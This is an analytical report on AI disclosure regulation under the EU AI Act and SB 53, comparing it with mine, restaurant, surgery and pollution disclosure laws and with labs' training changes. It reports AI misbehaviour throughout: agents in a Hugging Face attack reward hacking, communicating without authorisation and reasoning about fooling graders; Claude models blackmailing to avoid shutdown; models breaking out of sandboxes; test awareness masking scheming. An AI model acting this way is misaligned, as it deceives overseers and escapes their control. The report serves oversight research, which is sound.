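The AI Office knew of all four incidents despite the uncertainty over the law, but the table can only include incidents that became public. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee also said that OpenAI closely monitors its internal coding agents but runs evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. If nobody noticed an incident on that system, no reporting deadline would have started.

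### What regulators have done since August

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, after the attack and both companies' announcements. People who work with AI developers can now report suspected violations to the office through a confidential channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Accounts differ on how far the office's powers go. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office can't keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. Gao writes that the office may require a provider to withdraw a model, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also lists recalls among the office's powers. Even if the office can legally order a withdrawal, Scannell has a practical point, because the model might remain available on the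 internet.

On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, who represents such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

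More than 30 companies received requests, according to MLex. The Commission didn't name them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

By October the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, though it's unclear whether this was part of the August round. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office sent the requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered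 insufficient. This is the best public evidence that a regulator has read what developers sent and asked for more.

The office has few people for this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August, although staff elsewhere in the office presumably help. The office can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which first met shortly before enforcement began.

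California's Attorney General announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but his November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns how the company ran its tests, not whether it should have filed a report.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, tried to get California to enforce OpenAI's own promises, alleging that the company had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires little more than following a safety plan the company chose itself. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

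The group complained again in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. Outsiders can detect this kind of breach without access to the company because they can see that a document is missing, but judging whether a published assessment is accurate is much harder.

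### The largest possible fines

The maximum EU fine for a provider of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 7% figure in some news reports is the maximum for other breaches of the AI Act. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to O'Melveny.

For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum fine of 3% is $900 million, or about 11 days of revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or about 18 minutes of revenue. California would have to prove 900 separate violations to reach the European maximum.

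California's maximum penalty for hiding an incident depends on how a court would count violations. If failing to report is one violation, the maximum is $1 million. If every day of silence were a separate violation, 60 days could cost $60 million, still only a fifteenth of the European maximum. At $1 million, a large developer would probably worry more about the publicity and legal costs of a state lawsuit than about the penalty.

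The European maximum also overstates what a company should expect to pay. A developer that saw a 5% chance of the full fine would have an expected cost of $45 million, and the Commission could impose far less. The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. After it fined Google $1 billion under a different law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

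Still, the AI Office can fine a developer without proving that its model was dangerous. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a provider can be fined for refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The August and October requests therefore have some force even if lawyers never agree about Article 2(8), though a company might challenge a request by arguing that the Act doesn't cover the model.

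### Who checks what developers report

Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. METR and Redwood Research examined only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how effective its safeguards were, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problems.

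As a result, the public has a fairly detailed account of what the agents did but a poor one of what OpenAI knew and when, which is what reporting deadlines depend on. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised the investigators' work but said it barely addressed OpenAI's failures as an organisation. Members of Congress have demanded key records from the company, with little success.

In November 2026 METR, which had access to internal data, reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that it understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. The pace matters for loss of control because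 a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to check each one.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could test the August report against evidence that the report's readers never saw, so those readers have to take much of METR's correction on trust. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and a regulator could solve the problem by reading the full version in confidence. SB 53 doesn't expressly empower Cal OES to demand that version, but the AI Office can request documents and would have good reason to ask for these.

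METR's finding shows that a long, fairly candid report can be wrong in a way that only someone with inside access would notice. It doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone deliberately, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a review that embarrassed it. A developer with more to hide could refuse such a review, since neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to let an outsider check its whole risk report against internal data.

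The AI Office is better placed than California to check what it is told, because it can evaluate models itself. Its experience before August suggests why it needed the power to require access. The Next Web reports that the EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June.

Regnier has said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. This should improve the reports companies submit, but it won't reveal incidents they missed. In the wiki case, people outside both OpenAI and the AI Office discovered the incident.

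### How much time the regulators have had

In defence of both regimes, enforcement is only months old. The AI Office had no power to compel answers when the Hugging Face attack happened. It sent formal requests 22 days after gaining that power, and by October it had rejected what two of the most important developers had volunteered. It often takes a few contested cases to establish what a new law requires, and the Commission may still decide that the Act covers models that escape from a test.

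The defence is weaker for California. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by July, and Cal OES answered the question about the threshold without apparent difficulty. More experience won't change the words "materially increased catastrophic risk". Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the legislature would have to update the definition.

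Outsiders have also seen very little of what Cal OES receives. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, though the agency can share them with legislators and the governor. From 2027, it must produce a report on the incidents submitted by developers and the public, according to CalMatters (2025). If that report lists no deception incidents for 2026, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred, developers failed to notice them, or developers judged them below the threshold.

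## What disclosure laws in other industries did to conduct

The EU and California rules are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on conduct. Economists have studied older disclosure laws in industries from mining to heart surgery and found mixed results. Companies usually changed something once they had to publish figures that could embarrass them. Whether this made anyone safer depended largely on who produced the figures and how easily companies could improve them without improving safety.

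Most of these studies estimate a law's effect by taking the change among firms it covers and subtracting the change over the same period among similar firms it doesn't cover. The estimate is fair if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

### Mine safety in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about financial regulation. The clause required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list serious safety citations in their financial reports. If inspectors issued an imminent danger order, the company also had to file a separate notice within four business days.

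The federal mine inspectorate had been posting citations on its website since 2000, though few people visited it. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) could therefore isolate the effect of putting the information where investors would see it. They compared mines owned by the 151 companies under the rule with mines whose owners were not registered. At the companies' mines, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%.

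The fall in injuries is more convincing than the fall in citations, because citations can also fall if inspectors become lenient. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends in the decade before the law, and had reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that covered both. The improvement in safety also reduced output per hour worked at coal mines under the rule, which cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue.

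Investors seem to have supplied some of the pressure. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% around an imminent-danger notice, and mutual funds, especially socially responsible funds, reduced their holdings. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, fund ownership fell more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website.

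### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to display in their windows. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory and 3.9% where it was voluntary. They had no ungraded restaurants for comparison, because every restaurant in the county received a card at its next inspection.

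Customers responded to the grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene score. When restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Jin and Leslie's best-known result, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was already falling across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the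 other southern counties as if they had introduced grades, the estimated effect was roughly the same.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they report that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, the comparison that best accounts for the outbreak. This doesn't prove that the grades were useless, because Ho and colleagues wrote in an earlier version of their paper that improved designs lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

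Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the findings that restaurants got better grades and earned more from them still stand. It is uncertain how much safer the food became. Some of the rise in scores may have come from inspectors becoming more lenient over time. The Transparency Policy Project cites evidence of this, along with research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

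### Surgeons who turned patients away

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Death rates among bypass patients fell, and several studies credited the "report cards" with dramatic improvements in care.

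Another possible explanation was that surgeons had started choosing easier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, each with a 1% risk of death, and 20 sicker ones, each with a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 will die. If the surgeon turns away half the sicker patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 will die, which lowers the death rate to 2% without any improvement in skill. Adjusting for how sick patients are corrects this only if the state's analysts can see everything about a patient that the surgeon can.

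Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided the problem by studying all elderly Medicare patients admitted with heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because hospitals can't easily choose who has a heart attack. After the report cards, hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania performed more bypass operations relative to those in other states, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a percentage point.

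When Dranove and colleagues then looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, as the earlier studies had, the report cards appeared to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. The published measure had improved while the sickest patients were receiving worse care. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons admitted accepting only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

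The report cards did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. The study covers only the first few years, and poor surgeons may have improved or given up the operation later. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness, not just those who had a particular operation, which would leave providers less room to select patients.

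### Toxic releases that fell on paper

The US Toxics Release Inventory requires industrial plants to report how much of certain chemicals they release. *Stolen Inventory*, a defence of the programme published in the 2000s by the campaign group EWG, says that reported releases had fallen by 65% since 1989 and that disclosure is widely credited for the reductions. But the 65% figure has no comparison group, and the plants report their own releases.

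*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the emissions that plants reported with readings from the government's air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. The paper also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, and invented or carelessly estimated figures often break this pattern. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid broke it, although the monitor readings followed a similar pattern.

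Some of the decline came from plants that no longer had to report. A plant is exempt if it uses less of a chemical than a set threshold, so a plant just above the threshold can cut its reported releases to zero by using slightly less, while polluting almost as much as before. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimates that this could account for up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts and could put plants in the wrong quarter of the rankings up to 45% of the time.

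People acted on the inventory anyway. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) found that when the government added power plants and other industries in 2000, home prices fell near those facilities. A public reaction therefore does not guarantee that the disclosed figures are accurate.

SB 53 also has thresholds, so developers could report fewer incidents of deception to Cal OES next year without their models having become more honest. They might have trained more models with fewer than 10^26 operations, or decided that more episodes fell short of "materially increased" risk.

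### Reports on corporate responsibility

Of these cases, corporate responsibility reports are the closest in form to the AI rules, because companies largely choose how to describe their policies and results. In 2008 China required firms in two stock-exchange indexes to publish them. The rule did not require firms to spend money, but Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, found that the firms became less profitable. HKUST's summary of the research, *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), says that pollution also fell and notes that the reports gave officials and campaigners a way to pressure firms.

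Another Chinese rule required some firms to report their poverty relief work in addition to their general reports. *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and colleagues) found that these firms spent more on fighting poverty but also polluted more. The rise in pollution was concentrated among firms short of money or facing fierce competition. An AI developer under similar pressure might improve whichever safety result it has to publish and neglect the others.

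A 2014 European Union directive required large listed companies to report on social and environmental matters from the 2017 financial year. *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that companies increased their socially responsible activity, mostly those that had previously done and reported little. The increases began before the directive took effect. If AI developers also act early, comparing their conduct just before and after August 2025 would understate the Code's effect.

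The directive had less influence in the most polluting sectors. *Corporate environmental performance under the NFRD* (Ernst, 2025) measured greenhouse gas emissions, water use and waste, and found an overall improvement but none in energy, materials and utilities. The directive did not require companies to use common indicators, and it let them leave a subject out if they explained why. SB 53 gives developers similar freedom over how they describe their approach to risk.

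### What reports on deception lack

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Fung, Graham and Weil, is the best-known general account of these laws. It argues for "targeted transparency", which Ho and colleagues describe as information that is simple and relevant at the moment of decision. The book's model was the Los Angeles restaurant grade, so the doubts about the illness data weaken its best example, though diners clearly used the grades.

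The cases above suggest four conditions for disclosure to change conduct: a comparable measure, an audience that can act on it, independent checking, and consequences for looking bad. Reports on model deception don't fully meet any of them.

A diner can tell that an A is better than a B without knowing anything about food safety. Readers can't compare two developers' figures on deception this way, because the companies test different behaviour in different settings. A common grade would help readers but could also distort developers' conduct. Phillip Leslie, co-author of the restaurant study, warned in a Stanford GSB article (2005) that health insurers given a report card might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if its criteria were not the ideal ones for them.

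Few customers choose a model by how often it deceives its developer. A diner who ignores a C hygiene grade may get ill, but a company that buys a deceptive coding agent may lose very little, since most of the harm from a loss of control would fall on other people. Disclosure can still affect conduct when customers can hardly switch suppliers, as with household water. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) cite earlier research on a 1996 requirement that water suppliers mail information about violations to the households they serve. Total violations in Massachusetts fell by 30 to 44%.

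For AI, regulators, legislators and investors could play that part. The mining study suggests that where information is published matters as well as what is published. Google and Meta are listed companies, so a short standard statement in their financial reports about losses of control might put more pressure on them than another 50 pages in a system card.

The clearest difference between the mine and toxic-release cases is independent checking. Federal inspectors must visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. AI developers mostly test their own models for deception, and no regulator routinely repeats the tests.

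How much a company loses by looking bad is harder to judge, since it depends less on California's small fines than on publicity and lost business. Heavier penalties alone would not be enough, because they encourage gaming as much as improvement unless gaming is already difficult. New York's surgeons had a great deal to lose from a bad figure, which is why some turned patients away.

A developer could easily lower its reported rate of deception by running more short tests, much as a surgeon can improve reported results by turning patients away. Suppose its model deceives in 5% of long, unsupervised tasks and 0.1% of short ones. The developer would report deception in 2.55% of tests if it ran equal numbers of each, but only 0.59% if nine tests in ten were short. Fixing the population in advance, which Dranove and colleagues propose for surgeons, would work here too. For example, a rule could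 require a result for a random sample of all internal use.

### Where the comparison fails

Los Angeles inspected restaurants at random times because they can clean up before an expected visit. Surprise is less useful against a model that recognises a test from its content. A restaurant owner who hides a dirty kitchen also knows that it is dirty, but a model may deceive its own developer, who can then report every result honestly and still be wrong about the model.

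Researchers in the other industries could also check the published measure against other data, using injuries for the mines, hospital records for the surgeons and air monitors for the chemical plants. Nobody keeps a similar count of AI models' successful deceptions, because a deception that fools everyone goes unrecorded.

The firms in these studies also mostly knew how to improve. A restaurant can keep its food cold, and a mine owner can fix what the inspector cited. Developers have no equally reliable way to make a model honest, but they can quickly make it look honest by training against the monitor. The disclosure pressure that improved restaurant hygiene could therefore make deception in models harder to find.

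Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the AI Office can read every report closely, which no county could do for 20,000 restaurants. But the small number also makes the effects of disclosure harder to measure. Jin and Leslie had data on 13,544 restaurants, and Dranove and colleagues had data on about 1.8 million heart attack patients. With so few developers, nearly all of them under at least one of the two regimes, there is no adequate comparison group.

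## Whether disclosure duties have changed how models are trained

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed how they train their models since the European duties began in August 2025. In their main published accounts of these changes, they credit research, failed tests and the incidents of summer 2026, and mention neither the Code nor SB 53. The law may still have had some influence, since companies don't have to explain why they train as they do. But other explanations fit the documented changes better.

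### What would show that the law had an effect

The easiest thing to check is whether a change in training came before or after the duties took effect, on 2 August 2025 in the EU and 1 January 2026 under SB 53. An earlier change can't be a response to a duty already in force, though the developer might have been preparing for one, as some companies did before the EU's directive on social reporting. A later change is by itself only weak evidence that the duty caused it, because the leading developers adjust their training with nearly every model.

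Few developers fall outside both regimes, so the most useful comparison may be between Anthropic's own models. Most of its 2026 models fall below California's computing threshold. If Anthropic trained the few above it more carefully, SB 53 would be a likely reason.

A developer's statement that the law had changed its training would be the best evidence, though the developer could be trying to please a regulator. The lack of such a statement is weaker evidence that the law had no effect than it seems, because a company gets more credit for caution that appears voluntary.

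### Training a model not to scheme

The most direct attempt to train scheming out of a model became public about six weeks after the European duties began. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint work with Apollo Research on o3 and o4-mini. The researchers measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Covert actions are only a proxy for scheming, since a model could take them without any larger aim.

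The researchers wrote a short set of rules, the first of which forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, and to refuse the task and alert someone if it can't follow the rules. The researchers then trained the models to read the rules and reason about them before acting, hoping that the models would apply the principles in situations the training hadn't covered. To check this, other researchers independently built 26 tests that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

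Deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%, in an internal OpenAI test that used conversations typical of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable, because the tests measure different things in different ways, and says it doesn't fully understand why the second fall was smaller.

Some of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions may have occurred because the trained models had become better at noticing tests. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested from the models' chains of thought, and rarer when they added it. For example, a model might deceive in 10% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it suspects a test. If training raised the share of tests it recognises from 50% to 90%, its measured rate of deception would fall from 5% to 1%, but its behaviour in real use would stay the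 same. Ordinary capability training also made models more aware of tests, so a developer can't avoid the problem by leaving out anti-scheming training.

The law probably did not prompt this research. It predates GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August 2025, so most of the work probably took place before the European duties applied. OpenAI had already added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to its Preparedness Framework that April. It says it did the research because it expects scheming to become more dangerous as models improve. The research also used experimental versions of the two models. For GPT-5 itself, OpenAI describes a more modest measure, training the model to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossible or unclear.

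### Teaching Claude reasons as well as conduct

Anthropic overhauled its safety training after finding, in tests using invented scenarios, that Claude models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mostly to a gap in Claude 4's training. Nearly all the training examples of good conduct were conversations, but the scenarios required the model to act on its own with tools.

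Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of a model resisting temptations very like those in the tests, which helped surprisingly little. Transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning worked far better. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma worked just as well.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Rate of misaligned behaviour |
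|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations also gave the best results on a broader audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone them.

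Kutasov and colleagues write that these lessons underlie most of the changes to safety training between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in May and November 2025. The European duties began during that period but after the failed tests, and SB 53 was not yet in force.

Kutasov and colleagues add that Anthropic has used the techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5. Those models must include many that are too small for SB 53 to cover, so the law is unlikely to be the reason Anthropic uses them. The Code could still be the reason, because its threshold is lower.

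The researchers don't believe their techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating, and this limit became important in 2026.

### Accidental rewards for the chain of thought

Both companies try not to base reward on the chain of thought, and both have discovered that they had done so by accident. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its graders had seen models' reasoning during reinforcement learning. After an investigation, it concluded that this was unlikely to have made the reasoning much harder to monitor. It kept its policy against grading the chain of thought and is working on better ways to prevent accidental violations.

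OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood Research, which gave outsiders some basis for judging that conclusion. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. This is fairly favourable, but it depends on evidence that OpenAI gathered about its own models.

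Anthropic made a similar admission on 31 August 2026 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which reports that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. In April the company had frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. (An environment consists of a training task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the rule for scoring the attempt.) Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, with technical safeguards against accidentally including the chain of thought.

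During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others were broken or set up incorrectly. Anthropic reinstated them only after their owners had fixed them. But the company admits that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

Two months before the freeze, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The disclaimers are a small but clear example of the difficulty of training for honesty, since the grader was rewarding something that only resembled it.

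Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is harsher about these errors. It also warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer can see may push a model towards kinds that are more likely to go undetected. Anthropic's repairs could have this effect if the company removed only the environments in which its monitors had caught cheating. The risk seems smaller for an environment that someone has redesigned so that cheating no longer earns reward.

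Anthropic gives ordinary practical reasons for the April freeze. It was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and the accidental training had exposed messy code that had built up over time. By date alone, though, the freeze is the best candidate for an effect of the law, because it came after both sets of duties had begun and before the July incidents. Anthropic would also have had a legal reason to find out what its graders were reading, since signatories of the Code have to describe their training methods to the AI Office.

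### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, which contains its account of the July attack and a plan for its training. The report attributes the attack to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

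Training had encouraged some of this. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to copy it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the models in the attack. The hacking test then gave the models a strong reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

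The plan's main changes to training are these:

- **Stopping safely.** More graders will assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.
- **Distrust of other agents.** New environments will teach models to question unauthorised instructions from their peers.
- **Honesty.** OpenAI will train models to be more honest about their actions, uncertainty and failures.
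- **Earlier examples.** The text that models learn from before reinforcement learning will include more material on safe conduct.
- **Limits on training runs.** OpenAI will set levels of misbehaviour at which it must contain the model, correct it during training, or fix the problem before the next run.

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning. It paused this kind of training on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

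OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards to both the attack and the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. It also writes that many of the methods "were in development well before the incident". The attack therefore seems to have made OpenAI apply existing research faster and more widely, and it probably explains the pauses better than it explains the methods.

The plan could conflict with good anti-scheming practice, because OpenAI is extending its monitors across training while also adding reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour. If those reward models scored the chain of thought, or rewarded models for avoiding the monitors' alerts, OpenAI would be training against its own detectors. The plan doesn't specify how the company will keep the monitors separate from the reward models. This matters because the models in the attack reasoned very explicitly about trying to fool the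 automated graders, which helped OpenAI reconstruct what they had done.

Anthropic dealt with this problem more directly. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks after its own July incidents. During the pause, it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape or probe an environment, and it modified the version used in training so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

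The company also tested the effect of faulty tasks by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be vulnerable to cheating, then putting the model in simulations resembling the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports OpenAI's diagnosis, although training on 80 faulty environments is much worse than an ordinary training run. In a later assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic found no single root cause, but suggested that updated training environments had made its newer models less prone to biased reasoning.

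Fortune (2026) notes that both companies have identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Judging by their own accounts, they are becoming more alike in this part of training. Both are repairing tasks that reward cheating and have begun to use monitoring more widely during training.

A kind of disclosure that neither law requires contributed to this. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's public statement about the attack prompted Anthropic to investigate in July. The investigation uncovered Anthropic's three incidents, and the pause in training followed. If OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to Cal OES or the AI Office, Anthropic might not have known to look.

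### Sorting the changes by cause

| Change | Date | Reason the company gives | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains o3 and o4-mini against scheming | Published September 2025 | Scheming will become more dangerous as models improve | Research |
| Anthropic teaches Claude reasons and principles | Between May and November 2025 | Claude 4 failed tests | Research and testing |
| Anthropic discards three days of training | February 2026 | Signs of reward hacking | Testing, perhaps commercial need |
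| Anthropic freezes and rebuilds its environments | April 2026 | Accidental training on the chain of thought; faulty tasks outpacing checks | Internal failure, perhaps commercial need |
| OpenAI pauses training and adds new graders | July and August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Incident |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | August 2026 | Its own July incidents | Incident |

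Neither company gives commercial need as a reason, but some of these changes would probably pay for themselves. A coding agent that cheats on its tests, or buries its answers in disclaimers, is a worse product. Commercial need also works against safer training. OpenAI calls persistence over long tasks crucial to a useful model, and a model that learns to stop too readily will abandon work it could have finished. Anthropic was making new environments so quickly that its checks fell behind.

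None of these accounts cites the Code or SB 53 as a reason for a training choice, so the law never appears in the last column. This is moderate evidence that the duties had little direct effect, because both companies explain their decisions at length and could have mentioned a legal reason. But the accounts cover only these two companies and don't show why Google DeepMind or Meta trains its models as it does.

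It is hard to tell from timing alone what caused the latest changes. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, between the discovery of the attack and the publication of OpenAI's plan, so a response to the attack and a response to the new powers would have appeared at about the same time. The attack is still the better explanation because it accounts for details that neither regime calls for, such as rewarding models that stop when a task is impossible.

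### The pull towards pleasing the grader

Even as companies fix individual training tasks, models may be learning a broader bad habit from reinforcement learning itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. They call this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour earns the reward.

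Simply asking a model about this is no use, and a model may doubt a claim about its grader that appears in a prompt, so the researchers used training to change what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward one way of writing a repeated step in computer code and that OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code.

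The measure is the share of the first style in the first copy's code minus its share in the second copy's code. If the first copy used that style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap near zero would mean that the model sided with neither, and a negative gap would mean that it sided with OpenAI's leaders. (For comparison, the researchers also invented an EU law on coding style, which is the only European rule in any of this research.)

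Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed much less and stayed small, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The honesty of a late version of o3 depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded, while an early version's behaviour depended on this much less.

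The method also gave a plausible result on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat. According to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), that training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the main finding when it compared the open model Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the result for o3 may not be typical.

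The variety of training tasks is one possible explanation for such differences. If a model makes 10,000 attempts during training across ten kinds of task, it gets about 1,000 chances to learn a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets about ten. But working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, so the model gets 10,000 chances to learn that habit in both cases. More variety therefore weakens the narrow tricks that compete with the general habit, without weakening the habit itself.

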